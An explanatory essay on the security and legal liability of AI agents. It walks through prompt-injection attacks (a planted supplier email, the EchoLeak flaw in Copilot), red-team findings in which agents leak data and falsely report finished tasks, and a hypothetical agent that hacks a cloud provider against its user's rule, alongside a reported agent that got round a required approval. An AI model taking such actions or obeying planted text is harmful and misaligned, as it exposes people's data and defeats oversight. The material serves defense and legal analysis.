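Computer scientists described the underlying problem long before language models existed. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy wrote about a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory that also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records gave the compiler their file name as the place to save its output, and the compiler overwrote them. The operating system allowed this because it had checked the compiler's permission, not the user's. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate access on their behalf.

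An AI agent is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy. Hardy's user had to know a file name and a quirk of the compiler, whereas an agent accepts requests in ordinary English from anyone whose words reach it. Attackers can misdirect it through prompt injection. They can also lie to it, in which case they don't need to hide anything.

This kind of misuse is also hard to spot. When a thief uses a stolen password, the security team can look for a login from an unfamiliar place or at an odd hour, while a misdirected agent logs in from its usual place with its own credential and opens files it opens every day.

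### A supplier's email

Suppose the shop from the refund example also has an agent that answers suppliers' emails. It reads the inbox, looks up orders and contracts in a shared folder, and sends replies. An outsider wants to know what the shop pays a particular supplier.

1. The outsider sends an email that looks like a delivery query. Part of the text is meant for the software and asks for that supplier's prices in the reply.
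2. The agent reads the email to find out what the sender wants. The outsider's text is now in the same stream as the shop's own instructions.
3. If the model follows the text, the agent opens the supplier's contract. Its credential permits this, because looking up contracts is part of its job.
4. The agent sends a polite reply that contains the prices.

The attack works because the agent can see private data, reads content from people the shop doesn't control, and has a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Taking away any one of the three prevents this particular leak, though the agent remains open to other kinds of misuse:

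| What the shop takes away | Why the prices stay private | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to contracts and other private files | The agent has no prices to reveal | Make the agent send absurd or offensive replies |
| Emails from outsiders | The outsider's text doesn't reach the agent | Arrive in a message that a colleague forwards, or in a shared document |
| Every way of sending information out | The agent can look up the prices but can't pass them on | Make the agent change or delete the shop's records |

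An agent that answers suppliers has to read outside emails and send replies, so the obvious thing for the shop to limit is the agent's access to private data. The shop could let the agent see only the contract of the supplier who is writing, provided that something other than the agent verifies the supplier's identity.

Some ways of sending information out are easy to miss. An agent that can't send email but can open web pages can still send data out, because a page's address can contain data and the website's owner sees every address that visitors request. The trifecta also covers only leaks. If the agent can pay invoices, planted text might cost the shop money without revealing any information.

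### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explored, among other questions, how readily agents give things away to strangers. They used OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI assistant, to set up six agents on isolated virtual machines. The agents had email accounts, a memory that lasted between sessions, and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion.

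Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and was supposed to be in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by chat and email, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems, were deceived by someone impersonating the owner, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some used computing resources without limit. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

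In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent complained that it had breached his privacy, and the agent apologised. He told it that time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails, because filtering a list would be quicker. The agent sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the emails, it sent the contents of nine unrelated to him.

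In another test, the researchers filled a mailbox with the details of a fictional owner, including a social security number, a bank account and medical information. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number. But when the same person asked it to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number.

Neither case required hidden text. A stranger asked for things, and the agent couldn't reliably check whether he was entitled to them. This is the simplest form of the confused deputy problem. Con artists have long relied on urgency and a plausible story, and a receptionist can fall for the same approach. But an agent can search every email the company has received and hand over the list in seconds, which most receptionists can't do.

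The agents resisted some attempts. Shapira and colleagues also report that agents recognised an injection broadcast to several of them as a policy violation, and that one agent refused to help forge an email.

The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and didn't try to estimate a failure rate. One example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. If a stranger obtained nine private emails by asking, the agent can be misused this way, however many other strangers it turned away. The study can't show how often this happens, or which of the two models is safer, because the researchers improvised and didn't put the same requests to every agent. A company that wants to know the odds needs an experiment with a fixed number of attempts.

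Another fair objection is that the researchers gave their agents far more freedom than a careful company would. The software was also at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. A company could prevent some of the failures by restricting its agents. In one case, an agent disabled its own email setup to protect a secret that a stranger had confided to it, which it couldn't have done without permission to change that setup. But the email leaks required only the ability to read and answer messages, which any agent that handles correspondence has.

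### A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw it had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and she didn't need to open it or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's internal documents. Text in the email could then make Copilot put internal information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software requested that address automatically, and the attacker could read the information from the request.

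All three parts of the trifecta were present, although Copilot was only answering questions and did not need to send an email. A company that had listed the tools its assistant could use would probably have missed the way data could leave. Aim Security's email also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers, so no data is known to have been stolen through it. Customers could have done little about the flaw because the fault was in how the product was built.

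### Success rates and the number of attempts

Some developers measure how often injections work. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests included an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When the attacker had up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

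In a separate set of coding tests, none of the injections worked against the same model. Anthropic has released several newer models, so these numbers don't measure how its latest agents would behave.

The gap between one attempt and 200 tells a company more than either figure alone. If every attempt independently had a 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would be practically certain to succeed:

1 − (1 − 0.178)^200 ≈ 1

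The measured figure was lower, which suggests that every attempt failed in some of the tested situations, while attempts soon succeeded in others. A company cannot easily tell beforehand which kind of situation its own agent is in.

When a vendor quotes an attack success rate for a single attempt, a buyer should ask how many attempts an outsider would get in practice. An attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing and change the wording each time. But somebody monitoring the inbox may notice that many strange emails, and an attacker who doesn't see the agent's replies can't easily tell what to improve.

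### Why filtering doesn't settle the matter

One defense is to scan incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. CIANum and CNIL recommend combining filters on requests with models trained to resist misuse. They add that a filter can run every time an agent calls a model, not only on the user's first request. This helps against injection because the dangerous text usually arrives after the task has begun. They concede that no method is infallible.

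Filters have to cope with the fact that injections are rare and ordinary emails are not. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 supplier emails a month, of which 5 contain an injection. The filter catches 95% of injections and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary emails. (These figures are made up.)

- injections that get through: 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a month, or one every four months
- ordinary emails blocked: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a month

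About 95% of the emails in the quarantine folder are harmless, so an employee who has to release them will soon do so without much thought, and may release an injection too. The shop can make the filter less strict to save her time, but more injections will then get through.

Better filters would improve these numbers, but the harder problem is establishing whether the sender has the authority to make a request, which a filter can't determine from the text alone. Suppliers' emails are full of genuine requests, and a fraudulent one can be worded identically. "Please send future invoices to our new office" is routine if it comes from the supplier, and the start of a fraud if it comes from someone else. The agent that withheld a social security number and then forwarded the email containing it had much the same difficulty. It recognised a sensitive request when the wording was explicit but not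 when the same request took another form.

Researchers have got past most published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. Filters still stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder, so they are worth having if the company doesn't rely on them alone. The ICO advises organisations to use several layers of controls, so that when one fails, others contain the damage.

### Separating instructions from data

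A more promising approach is to accept that the model may be fooled, and to arrange the system so that this matters less. In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design of this kind, called CaMeL. It divides the work between two models and some ordinary code. In the supplier example, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees only the shop's request, for example to answer delivery queries. Before it has seen any email, it writes a fixed plan: take the order number from the message, look up the delivery date, and send the date to the address on file.
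2. A second model reads the email. It has no tools, and its only job is to fill in the order number.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the shop's rules before anything leaves.

Planted text reaches only the second model. It can make that model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a step that opens another supplier's contract, because the plan already exists and the second model can't change it. This protection works even if no one recognises the attack.

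CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles contracts. The company also has to write the rules about which data may go to whom, and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking employees for permission, and they may start to approve everything.

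An agent that must plan before it reads an email needs help when the right next step depends on what the email says, as when a supplier reports a damaged delivery and proposes two alternatives. A shop might therefore use a strict design for routine queries and send everything else to an employee, which automates less work than sellers of AI coworkers usually promise.

Separation also doesn't filter out false information, so an email with a fraudulent bank account number can pass through the system as well-formed data. It doesn't help either when the attacker's message reaches the agent as a request from the user, as in *Agents of Chaos*. In that case, the company needs to verify who is asking without relying on the agent's judgement, for example with a login.

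Companies can limit what an outsider can steal by dividing the work among several agents, so that the one reading strangers' emails has access to little sensitive data. CIANum and CNIL recommend giving each agent its own isolated memory, without automatic access to what the others have stored. They also recommend running agents in a closed environment, so that a leak can expose only the data inside it.

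### When a leak becomes a legal duty

If the agent reveals a supplier's prices, the shop may have broken a promise of confidentiality in its contract. If it reveals information about identifiable people, such as customers' addresses, data protection law applies as well. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. This covers accidents as well as attacks, so an agent that wiped a database of customer records, as happened at PocketOS, could cause a reportable breach without any outsider's involvement.

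Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. For a workplace agent, this will normally include the deployer. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, says that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, whatever the software does. In October, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", in a statement that also confirmed enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent incidents.

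Providers can be controllers too. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO has seen some developers claim that they are responsible only for a system's initial development, maintenance and security. The ICO replied that organisations should interpret "controller" broadly, and that whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls may become one. That could include a provider that fixes those settings in its product. A deployer usually sets at least some of them itself, so it may also be a controller.

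A controller must protect personal data with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a leak alone doesn't prove the measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. Judgments of that date don't bind British courts, though the wording of the law is the same. This burden of proof would be awkward for a shop whose agent could read every contract and customer file and answer any stranger, because the shop would have to explain why the agent needed that much access.

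Legal 500 reports that the ICO expects an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. It also suggests registering each agent with an owner and a set purpose. The January report says organisations shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Many companies do roughly that when they connect an agent to the whole shared drive.

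None of this is settled guidance. The ICO's *Next steps* warns readers not to treat the January report as a statement of its regulatory expectations, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* points out that the French note is also exploratory. Formal British guidance should follow in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a post by an ICO executive director. But a company can't wait for that guidance before securing its agent, because its duties come from legislation that already applies. CIANum and CNIL stress that agents remain fully subject to the GDPR.

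Under the UK GDPR, the controller must notify the ICO of a breach without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them directly. A provider that processes the data on the deployer's behalf must alert the deployer without undue delay. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

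The notification should describe what happened and roughly how many people and records it affected. This may be hard to establish when an agent has been misdirected, and asking the agent is an unreliable way to find out. In the test with the fictional owner, the agent first listed six emails for the stranger, then eighteen when he asked it to check again. In the case of the confided secret, the agent reported that it had deleted an email, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox.

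The company needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. CIANum and CNIL propose that systems record, for each task, the personal data used, the agents and outside services involved, and what they exchanged and in what order. A company could use such a log to work out in an afternoon which customers to warn. Otherwise, it may have to assume that the agent disclosed everything it could read, and notify far more people than the leak affected.

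The 72 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a company that discovers a leak after three months hasn't necessarily missed the deadline. But it will have to explain to the regulator why it took so long to notice.

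## When is a company bound by its agent's words and decisions?

A company's duties after a data leak come from legislation. Older rules about agency, contract and mistake, which judges developed for people, mostly determine whether a company must honour an order its AI agent placed or a promise the agent made to a customer.

### Legal agents and instruments

In law, an agent is a person, such as a sales representative, who acts for someone else, the principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that US courts often follow, both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. An agent who acts within their authority can commit the principal to a contract it has never seen.

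Software can't consent to anything, and the Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, an order placed by a company's AI agent is the company's order, just as a letter typed on its typewriter is the company's letter. Kolt notes that the Restatement limits this position to "at present" and cites only one article in support. Legal scholars have argued both sides since the 1990s. Some think the law should treat a computer like a human agent if the company uses it like one, while others think this would complicate the law needlessly.

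Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as an instrument matters most when it departs from its instructions. A human agent who exceeds their authority generally doesn't bind the company they act for. A company can't make that argument about an instrument, which has no authority to exceed. Treating AI agents as legal agents could therefore let companies escape bad deals. Suppliers would also be worse off than when they deal with a human buyer, who may have to compensate them personally for overstepping.

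IMDA's working group briefly considered agency rules, then concentrated on contract and negligence. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* reports that US courts have not yet ruled definitively on whether a company is liable for what its AI agent does outside its set limits. Until they do, lawyers apply agency rules by analogy.

### An order for 10,000 units

Suppose a manufacturer wants 1,000 units of a part at $5 each, but its AI purchasing agent orders 10,000, so the bill is $50,000 instead of $5,000. If a human buyer had placed the order, a court would consider actual authority, apparent authority and ratification.

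Actual authority is the permission the company gave the agent. Mondaq suggests that a command or setting could be evidence of express permission for an AI agent, and that permission could be implied if the company has repeatedly let the agent do similar things. If the manager typed "order 1,000 units", the agent had no actual authority to order 10,000. But if she told it to keep the factory in stock, the agent could choose the quantity. Ordering 10,000 was then a bad decision within its authority, and the company is bound by it. Since companies tend to give agents goals rather than exact instructions, many expensive mistakes will probably be of this kind.

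Apparent authority depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe from the company's behavior. The supplier can't see what the manager typed. If the company opened an account for the agent on the supplier's ordering site and paid for the last forty orders, the supplier has good reason to think the next one is genuine too. The company would reply that all forty were for 1,000 units. A cautious supplier might email to check and receive a confirmation from the same agent. The confirmation helps less than the supplier might expect, because an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. But the company chose to let the agent answer emails sent to that address, which may support the supplier's case.

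A company ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. If the manager finds 10,000 units in the warehouse and starts using the extra ones, she has probably ratified the order. Venable warns that leaving an unauthorised act unchallenged can have the same effect. This rule is harder to apply when the company has also automated the next step. A second AI agent might compare the delivery with the order, find 10,000 on both, and pay the invoice without anyone at the company learning of the mistake. A court could decide that the company knew because its systems held the information, or that it did not know until a person looked.

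An agent can also act with its company's full authority and still lack permission to use someone else's website, which is the issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

If the order is binding, the company doesn't necessarily lose the full price of the unwanted parts. Under US sales law, a seller that can resell rejected goods generally recovers the difference in price plus its expenses. If the supplier resells the extra 9,000 units at $4.50, the difference is:

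9,000 × ($5.00 − $4.50) = $4,500

If the parts are custom-made and nobody else wants them, the supplier can claim the whole $45,000, so it matters a great deal whether someone notices the mistake before production starts.

### Contracts that no person has read

Companies were making contracts by computer long before language models existed. The main American rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It takes effect only where a state enacts it. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

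The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". AI agents fit this definition easily. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The manufacturer therefore can't avoid the contract just by showing that no employee decided to buy 10,000 units.

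Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which, according to the comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. One of the drafters' examples is a computer that orders goods when stock data meet set conditions. A company can still argue that an order wasn't its act, for instance because a hacker sent it. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because an outsider's planted text causes the order, but the company's real agent places it from the company's own system with the company's credential. An innocent supplier would have a strong argument that the company should bear that risk, since the supplier had no way to see the planted text.

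The drafters called an electronic agent a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. They added that AI might one day allow programs to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They did not say what that would mean for the company using the program.

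Section 10 deals with changes and errors that occur when one party sends a record to the other:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. One followed it, the other didn't, and would have caught the error by doing so | The party that followed the procedure can cancel |
| A person makes an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, which gave no chance to prevent or correct it | The person can cancel by giving prompt notice and returning what they received, if they haven't benefited from it |
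| Any other error | The parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake decide |

The rule for people dealing with machines protects a customer who types 1,000 when she means 100, but not a company whose agent makes the same mistake. The parties can't exclude this protection by contract, so a shop whose agent takes orders by chat should have the agent read each order back and wait for the customer to confirm it.

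The manufacturer could benefit more from an agreed procedure. The Act counts callbacks and acknowledgements as such procedures, so a contract could require the supplier to call a named employee of the manufacturer to confirm any order above 2,000 units. If the supplier skips the call, the manufacturer can argue that it may cancel the order. That argument may fail because section 10 covers errors in transmission, and an agent that decides to order 10,000 units and transmits that number correctly may not have made one. Writing the right to cancel into the contract would be safer.

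Without such a clause, the manufacturer has to rely on the law of mistake. In American contract law, a party can escape a contract because of its own serious mistake mainly when the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or when enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. Even then, the party remains bound if it accepted the risk of the mistake.

### The Air Canada chatbot

An agent can also commit its company through what it tells customers. Lawyers who write about this usually cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot.

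In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within days, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

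Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is his summary of the argument, although Mondaq and others attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been odd even if a human representative had given the information, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

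Rivers decided that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it appeared on an ordinary page or came from a chatbot, and that customers needn't check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (These are Canadian dollars. The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Two of the sums are $10 out, both in the airline's favour.)

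This is a small claims ruling on written submissions and, as Business Law Today notes, not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well not have used a language model. Other judges don't have to follow the decision, and a better-prepared company might do better, for instance by showing how carefully it had tested its software. Even with a better defence, though, a company would probably still be responsible for the information its own website gives customers.

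The chatbot also only gave information. An agent with a payment tool might have refunded Moffatt immediately. Air Canada would then have had to ask for the money back, and the dispute would have been about the airline's mistake instead of Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's answer.

### Consumer law in the UK

In Britain, a regulator can act on this kind of misstatement without waiting for a customer to sue. IMDA cites *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), on how UK consumer protection law might apply to AI agents. IMDA considers that laws focused on outcomes, as consumer protection laws often are, still apply to anyone who acts through an AI agent.

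The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, so thorough testing may not protect a shop from a fine if its agent wrongly tells customers that they have no right to a refund.

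Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of their contract if the consumer takes it into account when buying. A British customer in Moffatt's position might therefore be able to claim for breach of contract without proving negligence.

### When the supplier is the legal agent

Companies also use software to make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to reject. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimants want to hold the software's supplier responsible for those decisions.

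Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever anyone intended. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software was recommending some candidates and rejecting others rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way." The possible legal agent is Workday, the company. Mondaq's summary confuses the two meanings of "agent"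 by suggesting that Workday's tools could be the agent.

In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) defends the ruling against the objection that employers can't control software whose workings they can't inspect. Under the Restatement, a principal needs the right to control its agent but doesn't have to use it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract. This argument seems right but incomplete, because customers have similar powers over many ordinary software suppliers. Workday differs from those suppliers mainly because it took over part of the hiring decision. Chang likewise distinguishes suppliers that take part in hiring decisions from those that only provide a tool, such as a database that doesn't score applicants.

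In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claims together, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In November 2025, the claimants asked to add three more people and claims of sex discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In March 2026, Workday asked for permission to appeal early. In June, the court let the claimants argue that the software may disadvantage disabled people by relying on signs such as gaps in employment, according to FMG Law.

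The court has found only that the claimants adequately alleged that Workday is the employers' agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. The claimants have not yet proved this, or that Workday's software discriminates. Even if Workday is liable as an agent, the employers remain subject to the same laws, and whether they can recover anything from Workday depends on their contracts.

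### Trades at 250 times the market price

The supplier's knowledge could determine whether the manufacturer is bound by its order for 10,000 units. If the supplier also uses software to accept orders, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran an exchange and was also its main trader. B2C2 traded there using its own software. The trouble developed like this:

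1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that priced its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges.
2. On 19 April, the exchange's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
3. That offer came from B2C2's software, which wanted about 10 bitcoin for each ether. The market rate was around 0.04. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed 10 as a fallback so that the software could keep running when there were few or no other orders.

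B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its user agreement described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. This defence usually requires that the other side knew of the mistake. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges, including Singapore's chief justice, decided for B2C2. The majority looked at what the programmer knew because, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, an algorithm generally does only what its programmer set it up to do. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen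 had chosen his price without knowing of any mistake, so the trades stood.

IMDA says the test concerns the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* is more precise and says the relevant period ends when the contract is formed. A programmer who discovers that other people's systems are making mistakes and leaves his software running to profit from them could therefore lose the deal.

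Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that the result of "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" called for a different test. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but the consequence of a serious error. He thought none could have, because the trades were made at 250 times the market price.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because nobody chooses the agent's answers the way Boonen chose the number 10. It is also unclear whether the programmer would be the developer that trained the model, the provider that wrote its standing instructions, or the employee who set the goal. IMDA's paper warns that a company could use this gap to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that its agent behaved unexpectedly.

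Unlike B2C2's software, an AI agent can also leave written reasoning as evidence. Suppose the supplier's agent writes in its log, "Ten times the usual quantity, probably a typo", and accepts the order anyway. No employee knew about the likely mistake and no programmer expected it, but it would be strange for a court to ignore the log. Treating the log as a reliable record of what the agent "knew" would also be risky, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

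Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to find knowledge inside a machine. But IMDA points out that parties wouldn't know whether a deal was safe until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable. The test also works best for extreme errors. A price 250 times too high is obviously wrong, but a customer who orders ten times as much as usual may have won a big contract.

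### Should companies have to honour their agents' mistakes?

The best reason to hold companies to their agents' mistakes is that the other party can't detect them. The company chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have capped its orders, while a supplier sees only an order that looks like any other. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that agency law exists largely to protect outsiders in this position.

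A general right to cancel would also be easy to abuse. Suppose the market price of the part rises from $5 to $6 before delivery. The manufacturer keeps quiet about its agent's error and saves $10,000 on the 10,000 units. If the price falls to $4 instead, it reveals the error and cancels. The supplier would lose either way, and it would be hard to prove that the manufacturer had noticed the error earlier.

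These reasons are much weaker when the other side has noticed the mistake, or plainly should have. A supplier that suspects an error in a company's order can easily phone to check. Holding the company to the order anyway would reward the supplier for keeping quiet and encourage people to look for badly configured agents. For example, a customer who persuades a shop's agent to promise her $6,000 for a $60 kettle hasn't relied on anything that deserves protection.

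The American law of mistake already comes close to this compromise, since it lets a party out of a contract when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. It is harder to decide what to expect of a supplier that has also automated its side. If only human knowledge counted, a supplier could improve its legal position by replacing an attentive clerk with software that never raises questions. Courts should therefore ask what a competent clerk would have noticed, which is close to Mance's approach. A reasonable objection is that traders in fast markets may resell within seconds and need to know that the deal will stand. This objection is much weaker for machine parts that won't leave the factory for three weeks.

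A company can improve its chances in advance by making its agent's mistakes easier to recognise. If the manufacturer has told the supplier in writing that it never orders more than 2,000 units without a call from a named manager, the supplier can hardly claim that an order for 10,000 looked normal. The notice would weaken any claim of apparent authority and give the supplier reason to know of the mistake. It only works if the supplier reads it or has set up its own agent to apply it.

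## Who pays when an agent harms someone in a way nobody intended?

An AI agent can harm people who have never dealt with the company using it and have no contract with anyone who could have prevented the harm. They have to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and mostly on negligence. IMDA's working group examined how negligence law would apply to a hypothetical case in which everyone seems to have behaved sensibly.

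### A class that opens at midnight

Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y, an agent that operates a web browser as a person would. She keeps her name, phone number and credit card details in a document stored with cloud provider Z, and has given the agent a link to it. Whenever she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data she hasn't authorised, or takes any other high-impact step.

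One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

1. At midnight Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document.
2. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get Alice's details, although Z's security meets the industry standard.
3. The break-in causes more downtime and costs Z money.
4. It also makes other people's documents public. Identity thieves use the data to steal from some of them.

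The agent wrote in its reasoning that the hack needed Alice's permission, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

The group also heard about a real case that makes this more plausible. A coding agent needed the head of engineering to approve a bug fix, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him.

Z and the strangers whose data leaked now want compensation. (Whether the break-in also violates computer-crime law is a separate matter.) To win a negligence claim, they must show all four of the following: a defendant owed them a duty of care, it breached that duty by taking too little care, the breach caused their loss, and the loss wasn't too remote from the breach.

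### Duty of care

In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough ("proximity"), and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and the strangers.

Proximity is the weak point in a claim against Y. Y has no dealings with Z's other customers, and if it owed them a duty, it would arguably owe one to the whole world. But companies want people to use their agents at scale and are often expected to fix security holes, so they can hardly say the public is not their concern. Some members thought that control over an agent could itself create enough proximity between a company and the people the agent harms.

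Courts in England and much of the United States are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. Z and the strangers lost only money. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every type of loss, so these claimants are probably better off there than in England.

### Breach

IMDA starts from what each party controlled and considers what it could reasonably have done with that control. The table condenses the results.

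| Party | What it could have done | Where the claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose known gaps | It may have done all this, and the safeguards still have limits |
| Tool supplier | Block websites known to be harmful | The browser tool worked properly and only carried out the clicks it received |
| Company Y | Test the agent for illegal or disobedient behaviour, build in approvals, disclose remaining risks | It is unclear how much testing is enough |
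| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch it work | She did tell it, and can't watch it all night |
| Z | Keep its security up to standard | It did |

Z is in the table because its own carelessness would reduce its compensation and could make it liable to the strangers. The group also wondered whether a business like Z should now take special measures against agents, such as the puzzles websites use to keep software out. The answer may depend on how common agents become.

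The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She easily meets it, and probably took more care than most people would.

Y looks like the most promising defendant, because Alice could only write her permission rule in a prompt, which a model can override, while Y could have enforced it with software. Y would reply that software can easily detect a purchase, but that a break-in is harder to detect because it may consist of ordinary clicks and typing. A judge would then need experts to explain what comparable products could prevent at the time.

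### Causation

A careless defendant pays only for losses its carelessness caused. Z might argue that Alice's instructions were too vague, but the agent's reasoning suggests that clearer ones would have made no difference, because it recognised her rule and set it aside. If the court trusts that reasoning, which may not accurately explain why the agent acted, the claim against Alice fails.

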